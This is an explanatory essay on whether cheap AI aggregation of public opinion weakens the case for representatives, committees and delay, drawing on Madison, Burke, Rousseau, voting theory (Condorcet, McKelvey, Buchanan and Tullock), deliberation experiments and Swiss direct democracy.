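# Representatives, Deliberation and Cheap AI Aggregation of Public Opinion

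## What representatives, committees and delay do, and what AI makes cheap

In a representative democracy, citizens elect a small number of people to make laws for them, while in a direct democracy they decide on laws themselves, usually by voting on a text. Most democratic states rely mainly on representatives, and some add popular votes. As a result, there is usually a person, body or procedure between public opinion and a binding decision that examines, amends, delays or justifies the decision. Examples include an elected member, a committee, a required second vote and a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery. A general name for these is deliberative intermediaries.

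Part of the case for intermediaries such as representatives and committees has always been practical. Millions of people cannot meet in one room or study every bill, and until recently nobody could have read what each of them wanted in their own words. Large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, are making much of that work cheap. If practicality were the only reason for having intermediaries, they would gradually become unnecessary. They may also protect decisions against error and manipulation, but whether they do is harder to establish.

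### One question decided twice

Suppose a city has to decide whether to close its centre to private cars.

In one version, an AI system messages every adult on Monday and sorts the replies into for and against. On Tuesday it reports 56 percent in favour, and the ban starts on Friday. In the other, the same proposal goes to a council committee. A home-care agency testifies that its nurses drive from patient to patient all day, so the committee exempts care workers. Councillors from the outer districts agree to back the ban in return for two new bus lines. The council passes the amended text, waits three months as its rules require, and votes again.

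The Monday poll only aggregates, which means it turns many individual opinions into one collective result by a fixed rule. The council also aggregates when councillors vote, but it spends most of its time on deliberation, in which people weigh reasons and evidence together before deciding and may change what they want as a result.

Suppose that most of the people who answered yes on Monday wanted cleaner air and had never thought about the nurses. The ban is then an error because it fails by their own aims. A decision is also an error if it contradicts itself or rests on false beliefs. Manipulation means changing a result by inventing participants, deceiving real ones, or controlling the question, the timing or the counting. A parking company that registers ten thousand invented residents manipulates the poll. So does a mayor who has the system ask "Do you want cleaner air?" and reports every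 yes as a vote for the ban. The parking company can also exploit the slow route, by persuading the committee's chair over lunch to grant an exemption so broad that it defeats the ban.

The council in this story performed five functions, and AI affects some more than others. The council chose the question. It amended the proposal and traded one issue against another. Its members had to give reasons, and its rules caused delay. Its members are also accountable, since voters can remove them if the ban goes badly, whereas a count gives voters nobody to remove.

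When the public votes directly on laws, other people still perform these functions. Californians can write a law and force a public vote on it by collecting signatures, a procedure called a popular initiative. The proponents write the law, and the state's Attorney General writes the title and summary that appear on the petition, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Proponents and their opponents can also negotiate changes before the vote. When the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed an initiative on chatbots and minors, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed a competing one that mirrored a law the governor had already signed, which critics called manipulative, according to CalMatters (2026). The two sides then negotiated a merged text. Voters can only approve or reject the negotiated text of such a measure. Lawmakers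 cannot amend it later without voter approval unless the text allows it, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The merged text allowed amendments by a two-thirds vote of the legislature and the governor's signature.

### Madison and Burke

James Madison made the best-known defence of intermediaries in *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787 supporting ratification of the United States Constitution. He worried about faction, by which he meant a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. Madison saw no acceptable way to remove the causes of faction, because abolishing liberty would be worse than faction itself and nobody can give all citizens the same opinions and interests. He concluded that the remedy was to control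 its effects. The majority can outvote a minority faction, but in a small direct democracy nothing protects the weaker party from a majority faction.

Madison offered two remedies, election and size. Passing opinion through an elected body could "refine and enlarge the public views". A large country holds more interests, so a majority with a common motive to oppress is less likely to form, and if one does, its scattered members will find it harder "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison". This second safeguard gets less attention today, but cheap polling bears directly on it because it relied partly on the difficulty of communicating across a large country. If a system polls the whole country overnight and publishes the results, any majority can learn its strength by morning, even if the elected chamber is unchanged.

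*The Federalist 63* (March 1788), which scholars generally attribute to Madison although Alexander Hamilton also claimed it, argues for delay because the people sometimes call for measures they will later regret. Passion can lead them into error, and "interested men" can manipulate them with "artful misrepresentations". A senate can "suspend the blow" until the public has had time to think, but the community's settled view ought to prevail in the end.

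The same essay also argues that when a policy depends on a long chain of connected measures, an assembly that sits for a year cannot fairly answer for the result, and voters cannot work out which assembly did what. Likewise, a tenant on a one-year lease cannot fairly answer for improvements that take six years. Madison therefore wanted one body that sat long enough to be held responsible for the outcome. By that standard, a weekly count of opinion is worse than an annual assembly, because respondents are responsible only for that week's answer.

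Madison's historical evidence is thin. He relied mainly on Sparta, Rome and Carthage, which he took to be the only long-lived republics and which all had senates. He said they were unfit to imitate, and he did not count the republics that had a senate and fell anyway. He also admitted in the earlier essay that the effect of representation "may be inverted" if men of "sinister designs" win election by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people. He expected this to be rarer in large electorates, because a candidate would have to deceive more people.

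Edmund Burke defended a different function, the giving of reasons. In November 1774, the voters of Bristol had just elected him to the British Parliament alongside a colleague who favoured binding instructions from constituents. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke granted that the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will, but he held that lawmaking is a matter of judgment. He objected that under binding instructions "the determination precedes the discussion" and the people who decide are three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He concluded that a member owes constituents close attention, great respect and his independent judgment, and betrays them if he gives that judgment up. He saw Parliament as the deliberative assembly of one nation, not a congress of ambassadors from rival interests.

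Cheap communication overcomes the three hundred miles between Bristol's voters and the debate. An AI system could carry the arguments to every voter before asking for an opinion, but it won't ensure that discussion comes before decision unless somebody designs it to. A poll that collects fixed preferences and adds them up necessarily puts the decision before the discussion.

Burke acted on the principle in his Bristol speech and lost his seat there as a result. An editor's note to the speech records that he went against his constituents' wishes, saw that he could not win in 1780, and withdrew from the poll. The voters of Bristol had held him to account, but his patron, Lord Rockingham, undid this by giving him a safe seat, and he stayed in Parliament until 1794.

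### The case against representatives

Jean-Jacques Rousseau would not have been surprised by that. His chapter *Deputies or Representatives*, in *The Social Contract* (1762), rejects the idea that representatives can make law. He held that sovereignty consists in the general will of the people, and that a will cannot be handed to someone else: "it is either the same, or other". Deputies can prepare business as stewards, but a law that the people have not ratified in person is not a law. He wrote that the English think they are free but are free only while they are electing members of Parliament. He allowed representation in the executive, which merely applies the law. He also thought representation was a symptom of civic decline as well as a cause of it, because citizens who would rather pay than serve end up with "soldiers to enslave their country and representatives to sell it".

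Burke would reply that Rousseau treats law as a matter of will when it is a matter of judgment. Their disagreement about who should make law rests on a disagreement about what law is. Someone who thinks most political questions are about what people want will find Rousseau hard to refute, while someone who thinks they are mostly about what will work, and for whom, will side with Burke. The car ban clearly raises both kinds of question.

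Rousseau doubted that modern peoples could live by his principle "unless the city is very small". His reasons were largely practical. Roman crowds were so large that some citizens voted from the roofs, and the Greeks had time for assemblies because slaves did their work. AI aggregation of public opinion removes the crowding and most of the lost time, which makes his objection to representatives stronger than it has been for two centuries. But Rousseau may not have welcomed it, because in his well-ordered city "every man flies to the assemblies". Answering a message at a bus stop takes far less participation than that, and letting an AI proxy, a program that predicts a person's political choices, vote on one's behalf takes even less.

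Lobbying is a modern form of the complaint about selling the country. A few hundred legislators are cheaper to court than millions of voters, and they are often short of staff. News From The States, reporting on South Dakota's legislature in 2026, notes that lawmakers have long taken bill language from drafts that industry and interest groups pitch to them. CalMatters contrasted OpenAI's willingness to compromise over the chatbot initiative with how technology companies had banded together to get their way with lawmakers. These examples are little evidence of how often lobbies win. In the California case, a company also used both the initiative and the legislature at once, so abolishing the legislature would not have ended the lobbying.

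Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, a 2023 survey of 24 countries, found that a median of 74 percent believe elected officials do not care what people like them think. The share was 80 percent or more in Argentina, Greece, Nigeria, Spain and the United States. Sweden was the only country where a majority, 56 percent, thought that officials care. A median of 42 percent said that no party in their country represents their views well.

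These figures measure what people believe, which depends partly on who is in power. In Greece, 39 percent of the governing party's supporters said officials care, against 8 percent of everyone else. Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026) found that satisfaction with democracy in South Korea rose from 28 to 61 percent in a year, after an impeachment and an early election replaced the president. People who distrust their representatives do not necessarily want to get rid of them. In the 2023 survey, a median of 77 percent called representative democracy a good system, more than for any alternative, as the Daily Journal reported, though 70 percent or more also liked direct democracy. Still, representatives are in a poor position to ask people to wait when three quarters of them think their representatives don't care about them.

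### Costs that worked as filters

David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile who studies direct democracy, thinks expense did much to keep popular votes measured. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) argues that anyone launching an initiative used to need lawyers who could write a text that would survive judicial review, then an organisation that could collect hundreds of thousands of signatures, then a campaign, so anger alone was not enough. In his account, generative AI removes these filters, because one person with a subscription can get a coherent draft law in seconds, software can find likely signers and direct volunteers to their streets, and every voter can receive a message written for that voter alone.

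The evidence so far only partly supports this claim about drafting. AI use is spreading: The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44 percent of American state legislative staff had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 percent a year earlier. But checking a law takes work separate from writing it. In the US House of Representatives, lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel draft the bills. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, cites one person who has advised the office as saying that it spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them from scratch. The reported mistakes are small but have large effects. For example, a bill that defines "state" as the fifty states can cut Washington, DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Other bills confuse a tax credit with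 a deduction, or cite the wrong statute.

The increase in requests is smaller than the headline suggests. Requests to the office rose 72 percent in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same period of the previous one, but only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months, from 21,979 to 23,239. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, drawing on the same reporting, notes that staff who let a chatbot write the bill no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". Better models will probably make fewer drafting errors, but they may not fix this problem. Drafting was tedious, but it was also how someone in the building learned enough to give reasons for the text.

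A proposed California initiative to set up an AI safety commission needed 546,651 valid signatures, 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Its proponent filed it on December 1, 2025 and was cleared to start collecting signatures about nine weeks later, on February 5, 2026. AI can make each signature cheaper to find, but it cannot honestly sign the petition, and it does not by itself lower the number required or shorten the wait.

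AI probably saves the most work in reading what people write. Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), an essay on an idea he developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins, compares a ballot to a restaurant menu. Voters hold detailed views with many trade-offs, but a ballot reduces them to a choice between two or perhaps five parties and loses most of the information. An AI system could take in the detail, though Schneier called this science fiction at the time and added that human deliberation remains crucial. A post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, estimates that combining a hundred written opinions might once have taken five person-hours and now takes minutes, and that parallel systems could process millions in an hour. Even if these estimates are off, AI almost certainly makes the work faster.

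One commenter on that post defends the quiet bargaining politicians used to settle matters where constituents' wishes were inconsistent or misguided, and thinks a public, continuous synthesis of opinion would end it. Another says people report reliably on whether they are hurting, but much less reliably on what would help. The author largely agrees, and suggests the software could keep "My cost of living is too high" and set aside the demand for lower taxes attached to it. That may well be sensible, but whoever writes the sorting rule then performs the first of the council's functions, choosing the question, and few citizens would think to examine that rule.

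Once AI makes it easy to read public responses, governments can easily ask for them more often. California already runs a state deliberation programme, Engaged California, and has passed a law meant to make it last, according to Harvard's Ash Center. But Weinberg (2026) judges in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

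### Permanent plebiscite or augmented deliberation

Altman sees two directions this could take. In a "permanent plebiscite", governments and campaigners continuously submit decisions to immediate public opinion, with no institutions to counterbalance it. In "augmented deliberation", AI is used to improve public reasoning rather than to count preferences faster. He bases this contrast on his earlier research, which found that citizen-initiated votes can let people express grievances before those grievances turn into unrest, but only where there is informed debate, a strong civil society and trust in institutions. He expects AI to weaken all three conditions while making such votes more frequent.

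The most vivid part of the article is a scenario that Altman calls "fictional — but all too plausible". In the spring of 2029, an AI system with hidden funders stirs up anger over immigration in a large European country, drafts an initiative for mass deportation, runs the signature drive and fills online forums with fake accounts posing as mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. The scenario helps show how these steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will.

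Altman's real cases are weaker than the story. Hungary's government organized its non-binding Voks 2025 consultation on Ukraine's accession to the European Union in a matter of weeks and used the result to back a position it already held. In 2024, Qatar voted only a few weeks after the emir announced a referendum, and 90.6 percent agreed to abolish elections to the country's legislative council. Both cases show how a fast vote can help whoever controls the question and the timing. But rulers called both votes, no citizen had to collect signatures, and Altman does not suggest that either vote depended on AI. Comparing the number and quality of initiatives before and after drafting and campaigning became easier would test his argument, but he does not offer that comparison.

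Altman acknowledges that the old legal hurdles restricted effective participation to well-organised groups with access to lawyers. The hurdles sorted proposals by the money behind them, which is a poor measure of merit. OpenAI got through easily, but tenants or patients without a law firm had trouble. Cheap drafting is a clear gain for them, and neither Madison's nor Burke's defence of intermediaries depends on keeping such people out.

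Nobody designed these costs as safeguards and no law preserves them, so the protection they give disappears as they fall. California's nine weeks, by contrast, are part of an official procedure and will last until somebody changes it. A legislature that wants to keep the delay these costs used to cause now has to write it into law. Altman himself proposes this, with a compulsory cooling-off period between the date an initiative qualifies for the ballot and the vote.

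## Why counting opinions can go wrong even when every vote is honest

Suppose that in the Monday poll on the car ban, the parking company invents no residents, the mayor asks a fair question, and every adult in the city answers honestly. According to an old mathematical argument, the count would then be more reliable than the council simply because more people took part. The argument is good, but it depends on conditions that mass polls often fail to meet, and it covers only one yes-or-no question at a time. Counting has other problems when governments have to make decisions that fit together.

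### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the argument in 1785. He considered a group that votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. The votes are also independent, so knowing whether one person is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

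If 1,001 voters are each right with probability 0.51, about 510.5 of them are right on average, and a correct majority needs 501. The number who are right varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, so the average is roughly 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold, and the majority is correct about 74 percent of the time. With 10,001 voters, this rises to about 98 percent, because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters while the chance variation grows only with its square root. But if each voter is right with probability 0.49, a majority of 1,001 is correct only about 26 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

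By the same arithmetic, a better-informed council of 51 would match the 1,001 citizens if each member were right about 54 percent of the time. To match 10,001 citizens, each member would need to be right about 64 percent of the time. Hearings and committee work might well improve their accuracy that much. But to match a million independent citizens, each member would have to be right almost every time.

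All this assumes that there is a correct answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes as the controversial philosophical premise of the approach. There is a correct answer to whether the ban would reduce pollution, but there may not be one to whether cleaner air is worth a longer drive. If there isn't, voters can't be right about it 51 percent of the time. The theorem works only if politics is a matter of judgment, as Burke believed, but it then supports asking everybody, which he opposed.

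### Shared error

Independence is the condition that usually fails. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it does not make the votes independent in Condorcet's sense, because the same things may have influenced many voters beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such influences, including shared evidence, shared concepts, and heat or noise that impairs everyone's judgment. If the city's only newspaper misreports the pollution figures, its readers make the same mistake, and counting more of their votes does not cancel it out.

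Suppose that on 30 percent of questions everybody follows one source, which is right 60 percent of the time, and that on the other 70 percent they vote independently. The crowd's accuracy cannot exceed 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, however large it is. On the remaining 12 percent of questions, everyone follows the source and it is wrong.

A small change to this example makes the result much worse. In a classical model that the encyclopedia describes, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that on every question each voter has a 0.3 chance of copying the leader, and otherwise is right with probability 0.51. About 66 percent of votes are then correct when the leader is right, but only about 36 percent when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore sides with the leader practically every time and, like the leader, is right 60 percent of the time, however large the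 group.

| Voters | Fully independent | All follow the source on 30% of questions | Each voter copies the source with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 86% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 88% | 60% |

The last two columns have the same amount of copying, but in the last one it affects every question. If voters are right 51 percent of the time, the correct side leads by only two points, so in a very large electorate, a source that slightly more than 2 percent of people copy is enough to decide the outcome. AI proxies that run on the same model could also share errors in this way.

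Larger groups can still be more accurate under more realistic assumptions. The encyclopedia sets out a revised theorem in which the shared evidence sometimes misleads voters but helps them at least as often. Accuracy still rises with group size, but it levels off at the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. Beyond some size, a government that wants fewer errors gains more from improving what people know than from polling more people, so a poll of every adult in the city does not help the nurses if nobody has mentioned them.

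Deliberation can make a group's vote more or less accurate. When people share their sources, each of them relies on a wider range of evidence, but they also become more alike, so their remaining errors cancel out less. We cannot tell from the theorem which effect is larger.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even an accurate count can produce a decision that nobody could carry out. A country with a balanced budget might have three equal groups of voters. The Borrowers would accept a deficit to cut taxes without cutting spending. The Trimmers want to cut both taxes and spending. The Keepers want to leave both alone. A polling system asks the voters three separate questions.

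| | Cut taxes? | Keep spending? | Avoid a deficit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trimmers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keepers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cutting taxes, keeping spending unchanged and avoiding a deficit each win by two to one. Each group of voters gives consistent answers, but the three majority answers are inconsistent because a tax cut with unchanged spending leaves a deficit. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The combined result is an error by the standard of consistency, even though no voter made an error.

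An AI summary of public opinion could report all three majorities correctly and still be of little use to a finance minister, who has to decide which of them to disappoint. Somebody has to consider the questions together, as a parliament does when it must pass a single budget. Separate polls leave out this step, and adding respondents or improving the software that reads their answers would not help, because the measurements are already right.

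### Cycles and the order of votes

The obvious remedy is to ask about whole budgets. Each group then puts its own plan first, so no plan has a majority of first choices, and the result depends on second choices. Suppose the Borrowers most want the tax cut, so they rank the plans borrow, trim, keep. The Trimmers most fear debt, so they rank them trim, keep, borrow. The Keepers care most about services, so they rank them keep, borrow, trim.

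In a vote between two plans, borrowing beats trimming because the Keepers vote with the Borrowers. Trimming beats keeping because the Borrowers vote with the Trimmers. Keeping beats borrowing because the Trimmers vote with the Keepers. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever plan wins, two thirds of voters would prefer the same alternative.

A chair who decides the order of the votes can then pick the winner, because the plan that enters last always wins. A chair who wants to borrow holds the first vote between trimming and keeping the present budget. Trimming wins, then loses to borrowing. A chair who prefers to keep the present budget holds the first vote between borrowing and trimming. Borrowing wins, then loses to keeping.

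Voters who see this coming can vote strategically. Although the Trimmers prefer trimming to keeping, they could support keeping in the first of those votes so that it then defeats the borrowing they fear. But a chair who expects this can choose a different order and still get the borrowing plan. The chair manipulates the result through the procedure alone, without forging or miscounting votes, and voters who see only the final vote would have no reason to suspect it.

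With three plans, the chair can choose among only three outcomes, but the choice can be far wider when a policy involves several quantities. If people disagree about only one quantity, such as total spending, and each prefers outcomes nearer to their own ideal, the middle voter's position beats every alternative. When two or more quantities must be settled at once, there is generally no such position. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a chain of majority votes can then lead from almost any policy to almost any other, as long as preferences are continuous and no two people's preferences coincide locally. Someone who controls the agenda can even reach outcomes that are Pareto dominated, meaning that another available option would be better for some people and worse for nobody.

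McKelvey's theorem shows what is possible, and political scientists disagree about how often cycles occur in real votes. The agenda-setter in the proof would also need to know a great deal about everyone's preferences and be free to propose one change after another. No chair of a large electorate has had that knowledge until now, but a system that predicts how each citizen would vote on any proposal could supply it. The theorem has nothing to do with AI, but this inference from it gives a reason to worry about who operates such a system, even if its predictions are accurate.

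### Why committees make majorities stable

Legislatures do not usually wander from one policy to another in this way. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) looked for an explanation in their rules and considered what happens when members vote on one dimension of a policy at a time. For example, one committee may handle taxes and another transport, and the chamber may accept only amendments on the subject of the bill. Shepsle later developed the idea with Barry Weingast, and political scientists call the result a structure-induced equilibrium, a stable outcome that exists because of the rules.

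In the car ban example, suppose the council has three equal blocs. The first wants to close 10 streets and add four bus lines, the second wants 20 streets and no new lines, and the third wants 40 streets and two lines. Members consider ten streets as important as one bus line and support whichever plan is closer to their own. The middle position is 20 if the council votes on streets alone and two if it votes on bus lines alone. No amendment that changes only one of these numbers can win a majority against the plan for 20 streets and two lines, so that plan is stable.

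A different package could still defeat it. A plan to close 30 streets and add one line is closer to what the second and third blocs want, and together they have two thirds of the seats. The rules create stability by preventing a vote on that package, so a majority may be denied an outcome it prefers. They would also rule out the trade of bus lines for votes that got the car ban through the imaginary council, unless members arranged it informally between two votes.

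The rules also give committees power over the outcome. Suppose the city now closes no streets and the middle councillor would like to close 20. If a committee wants to close 40 and the council cannot amend the committee's bill, the committee can propose 39, and the middle councillor will accept because 39 is slightly closer to 20 than zero is. If the council can amend the bill, it will settle on 20. But suppose the council can amend the bill and the committee wants to close only five streets. The committee would rather keep zero than see its bill changed to 20, so it sends no bill, and no streets are closed even though a majority prefers closing 20 to closing none.

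Committees thus protect a majority from an unlimited agenda by giving a few people the power to limit it. Somebody has similar power over the Monday poll, because somebody decides which proposals it contains and in what order they appear. Voters can at least find out who chairs a council committee, but they may not be able to find out who makes these decisions for the poll.

### How many people should have to agree?

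So far a simple majority has been enough to decide. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, available online at Econlib), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what share of a group should have to agree. They imagined a person choosing rules for many future decisions without knowing which ones he will win or lose.

This person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm he expects from decisions that others make against his interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because he can then block anything that would hurt him. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, very steeply near unanimity, when each remaining person can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

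Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in this reasoning that favours 51 percent over any other share. The best threshold depends on the subject. When a decision could ruin someone, for example by taking their property, a rational person will accept much more bargaining in return for protection. Their example is a zoning rule in some American towns under which the owners of 20 percent of the neighbouring properties can object to a change of use, so at least 80 percent must consent. Committees and second chambers can have a similar effect, because a proposal that must satisfy several bodies chosen in different ways often needs the support of more than half the population.

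If agreement becomes cheaper, the best threshold rises. Let k be the share of people who must agree, E(k) the external cost, and cD(k) the cost of reaching agreement, where a smaller c means that agreement is cheaper. The total is

T(k) = E(k) + cD(k).

At the best threshold, requiring slightly more agreement prevents exactly as much harm as it adds in bargaining burden, so −E′(k) = cD′(k). If c falls, the extra bargaining is a smaller burden than the harm it prevents, so the best k rises. Suppose E(k) = 100(1 − k)² and D(k) = k². The best threshold is 100/(100 + c), which is one half when c is 100, two thirds when c is 50, and 80 percent when c is 25. The threshold approaches unanimity as c approaches zero, and *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of the book, likewise concludes that someone who could reach agreement with negligible burden should always want unanimous consent.

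AI gives governments a reason to require larger majorities only if it makes bargaining easier. This is an inference, since Buchanan and Tullock wrote long before AI could read millions of opinions. Their *The Costs of Decision-Making* explains that group decisions take time and effort mainly because people bargain, hiding what they would really accept in order to get more. A system that makes it easier to ask people and count their answers saves roughly the same effort whatever the threshold, so it doesn't change which threshold is best. A system that helps opponents find terms they can both accept would make bargaining easier, and would be a reason to raise the threshold. But people who know that a system is estimating their minimum terms have a reason to mislead it.

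Buchanan and Tullock admit that their model has little relevance where a society divides into fixed groups and one of them already dominates, because people there know which side they will be on. A high threshold also favours whoever benefits from present arrangements. Residents who suffer from a factory's smoke have to persuade more people before they can stop it, while the factory's owner need only refuse. Buchanan and Tullock do count the harm from leaving such matters to private choice, and reply that the residents could compensate the owner. That assumes bargaining is easy, and the residents may think it unfair to have to pay for clean air.

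### What discussion does to a crowd

None of this mathematics can show whether discussion makes people better judges. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested whether it does with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave the audience 20 seconds to answer each one alone. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again individually.

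The researchers compared the group answers with the first individual answers, using the 280 groups that had complete records. The average of four group answers, from 20 people, had 49.2 percent less error than the average of the first answers of all 1,400 people. A second chance to think does not explain the improvement, because on the four questions that people had not discussed, averaging their second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3 percent.

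Navajas and colleagues found that a single group did not do significantly better than the average of five people who had not talked. Discussion improved the estimate only when they averaged across several groups. It made the answers within each group more alike but pushed the groups further apart. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers in the auditorium. This is better evidence for holding many small discussions than for relying on one powerful committee.

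The researchers also ran the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students and asked how they had reached agreement. The students gave the highest average rating, 7.7 out of 10, to sharing arguments and reasoning together. This fits the main results, in which the groups were more accurate than any of seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers. However, the questions had answers that anyone could look up, and nobody in the audience stood to gain from a wrong one, conditions that politics often lacks.

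In an experiment described in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 citizens from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from a single city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Disagreement shrank within the groups and grew between the two cities.

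The experiment included only 63 people from two cities and did not measure accuracy. More extreme opinions are not necessarily worse. But the experiment does show that agreement at the end of a discussion is weak evidence that the group has weighed the matter well, since like-minded people can reach agreement by hearing mostly one side.

The two experiments can be reconciled. In both, discussion pulled the members of each group together and drove the groups apart. But the Buenos Aires researchers formed groups from people who happened to sit near one another, and averaged across them. In Colorado, the direction of each city's shift was predictable, so adding more groups from Boulder would only have repeated the same shift. Political bias does not always make a crowd less accurate, however. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study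 in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised, and a 2023 study which found that the outcome depends on how strong the bias is. Much therefore depends on who takes part, which is one reason citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery. Elected committees lack that protection when one party, or one industry's allies, hold most of the seats.

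## Switzerland: frequent popular votes inside a slow legislative process

Switzerland holds national popular votes far more often than any other country. *Citizen participation through direct legislation* (Kübler, 2024) counts 1,372 national referendums worldwide between 1900 and 2023, 625 of them in Switzerland. Because the country is also rich and politically stable, it is the usual counterexample to the view that popular votes lead to bad government. But a Swiss vote comes at the end of a procedure that often takes years, in which the government and both chambers of parliament examine the proposal and sometimes bargain with its sponsors. Switzerland is therefore good evidence about popular votes combined with deliberative intermediaries, but much weaker evidence about votes without them.

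### From signatures to a vote

A Swiss popular initiative proposes a change to the federal constitution. Its sponsors submit the text to the Federal Chancellery, the government's central office, for a preliminary check. They then have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures from eligible voters.

Once an initiative's sponsors hand in the signatures, the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, has a year to send parliament a report on the proposal. It has 18 months if it also drafts an alternative, according to the statutes quoted in International IDEA's *At which stage legality check is conducted?* Parliament then decides whether the initiative is valid. The text must keep to one subject, must be either a general proposal or a finished draft, not a mixture, and must not violate mandatory international law, such as the bans on torture and genocide. Parliament can declare an initiative wholly or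 partly invalid on these grounds, but it cannot amend a valid one or keep it from the voters.

Parliament's two chambers are the National Council, with 200 members, and the Council of States, or Senate, with 46. After an initiative is submitted as a finished draft, they have 30 months to recommend accepting or rejecting it. They can agree to extend this by a year if either chamber votes for an alternative of its own, according to International IDEA's *When does voting take place once an initiative is qualified for ballot?* If they cannot agree on a recommendation in time, the Federal Council must call the vote anyway, so parliament can delay the vote but cannot prevent it.

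The popular vote must be held within ten months of parliament's final vote, or of the deadline if parliament misses it. The *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1976) adds six months when a general election is near. Without that extension, voters wait at most 40 months after the sponsors submit their signatures, or 52 if parliament takes the extra year.

To pass, an initiative needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss equivalent of American states. There are 26 cantons, but six count as half each, so the threshold is 12 out of 23. This protects small cantons against large ones. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works*, only two initiatives, in 1955 and 2020, won a majority of voters but failed to win a majority of cantons.

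### Bargaining under threat of a vote

Parliament cannot amend an initiative, but it can answer with a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal appears on the ballot next to the initiative. An indirect one is an ordinary law, which takes effect if the sponsors withdraw their initiative or the voters reject it. Sponsors can also withdraw on condition that the law survives. If opponents then force a popular vote on the law and defeat it, the original initiative goes to the voters, so the sponsors keep their leverage until the law is secure.

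Sponsors gain more from this bargaining than from winning votes. Voters accepted only 26 initiatives between 1891 and 2024, 14 of them in this century. The Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) puts the acceptance rate at 11 percent, compared with 75 percent for constitutional changes that parliament proposes. But sponsors had withdrawn 96 initiatives by about 2016, according to Swissinfo's *Initiatives can be successful even if withdrawn*, 67 of them after parliament had drafted a counter-proposal. Voters had accepted 22 initiatives by then, so sponsors withdrew after a counter-proposal about three times as often as they won a vote.

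These figures do not show how much parliament conceded, since a weak counter-proposal counts as much as a generous one, and six of the 67 later failed in a popular vote. But parliament probably also changed the law in some of the 29 cases with no official reason for the withdrawal. One of the 96 initiatives demanded compensation for victims of a past foster-care system, and its sponsors withdrew it after parliament approved the government's counter-proposal. The justice minister had argued that a law would take effect sooner than a constitutional amendment, which can take years to carry out.

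The optional referendum lets citizens force a vote on a law that parliament has already passed if they collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days. That is an average of 500 a day, compared with about 180 for an initiative. A simple majority of voters then decides, with no majority of cantons required. Voters can block the law but not rewrite it. Although the timetable is quicker than for an initiative, parliament has already debated the law before the signatures are collected.

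Opponents of a law rarely force a referendum on it. Kübler reports that they challenged only about 5 percent of laws in the last decade, and that voters approved more than 70 percent of those. He thinks the threat of a vote matters more than the votes themselves. Before a bill reaches parliament, the government consults interest groups and parties, pays special attention to those strong enough to force a referendum, and softens whatever they object to most.

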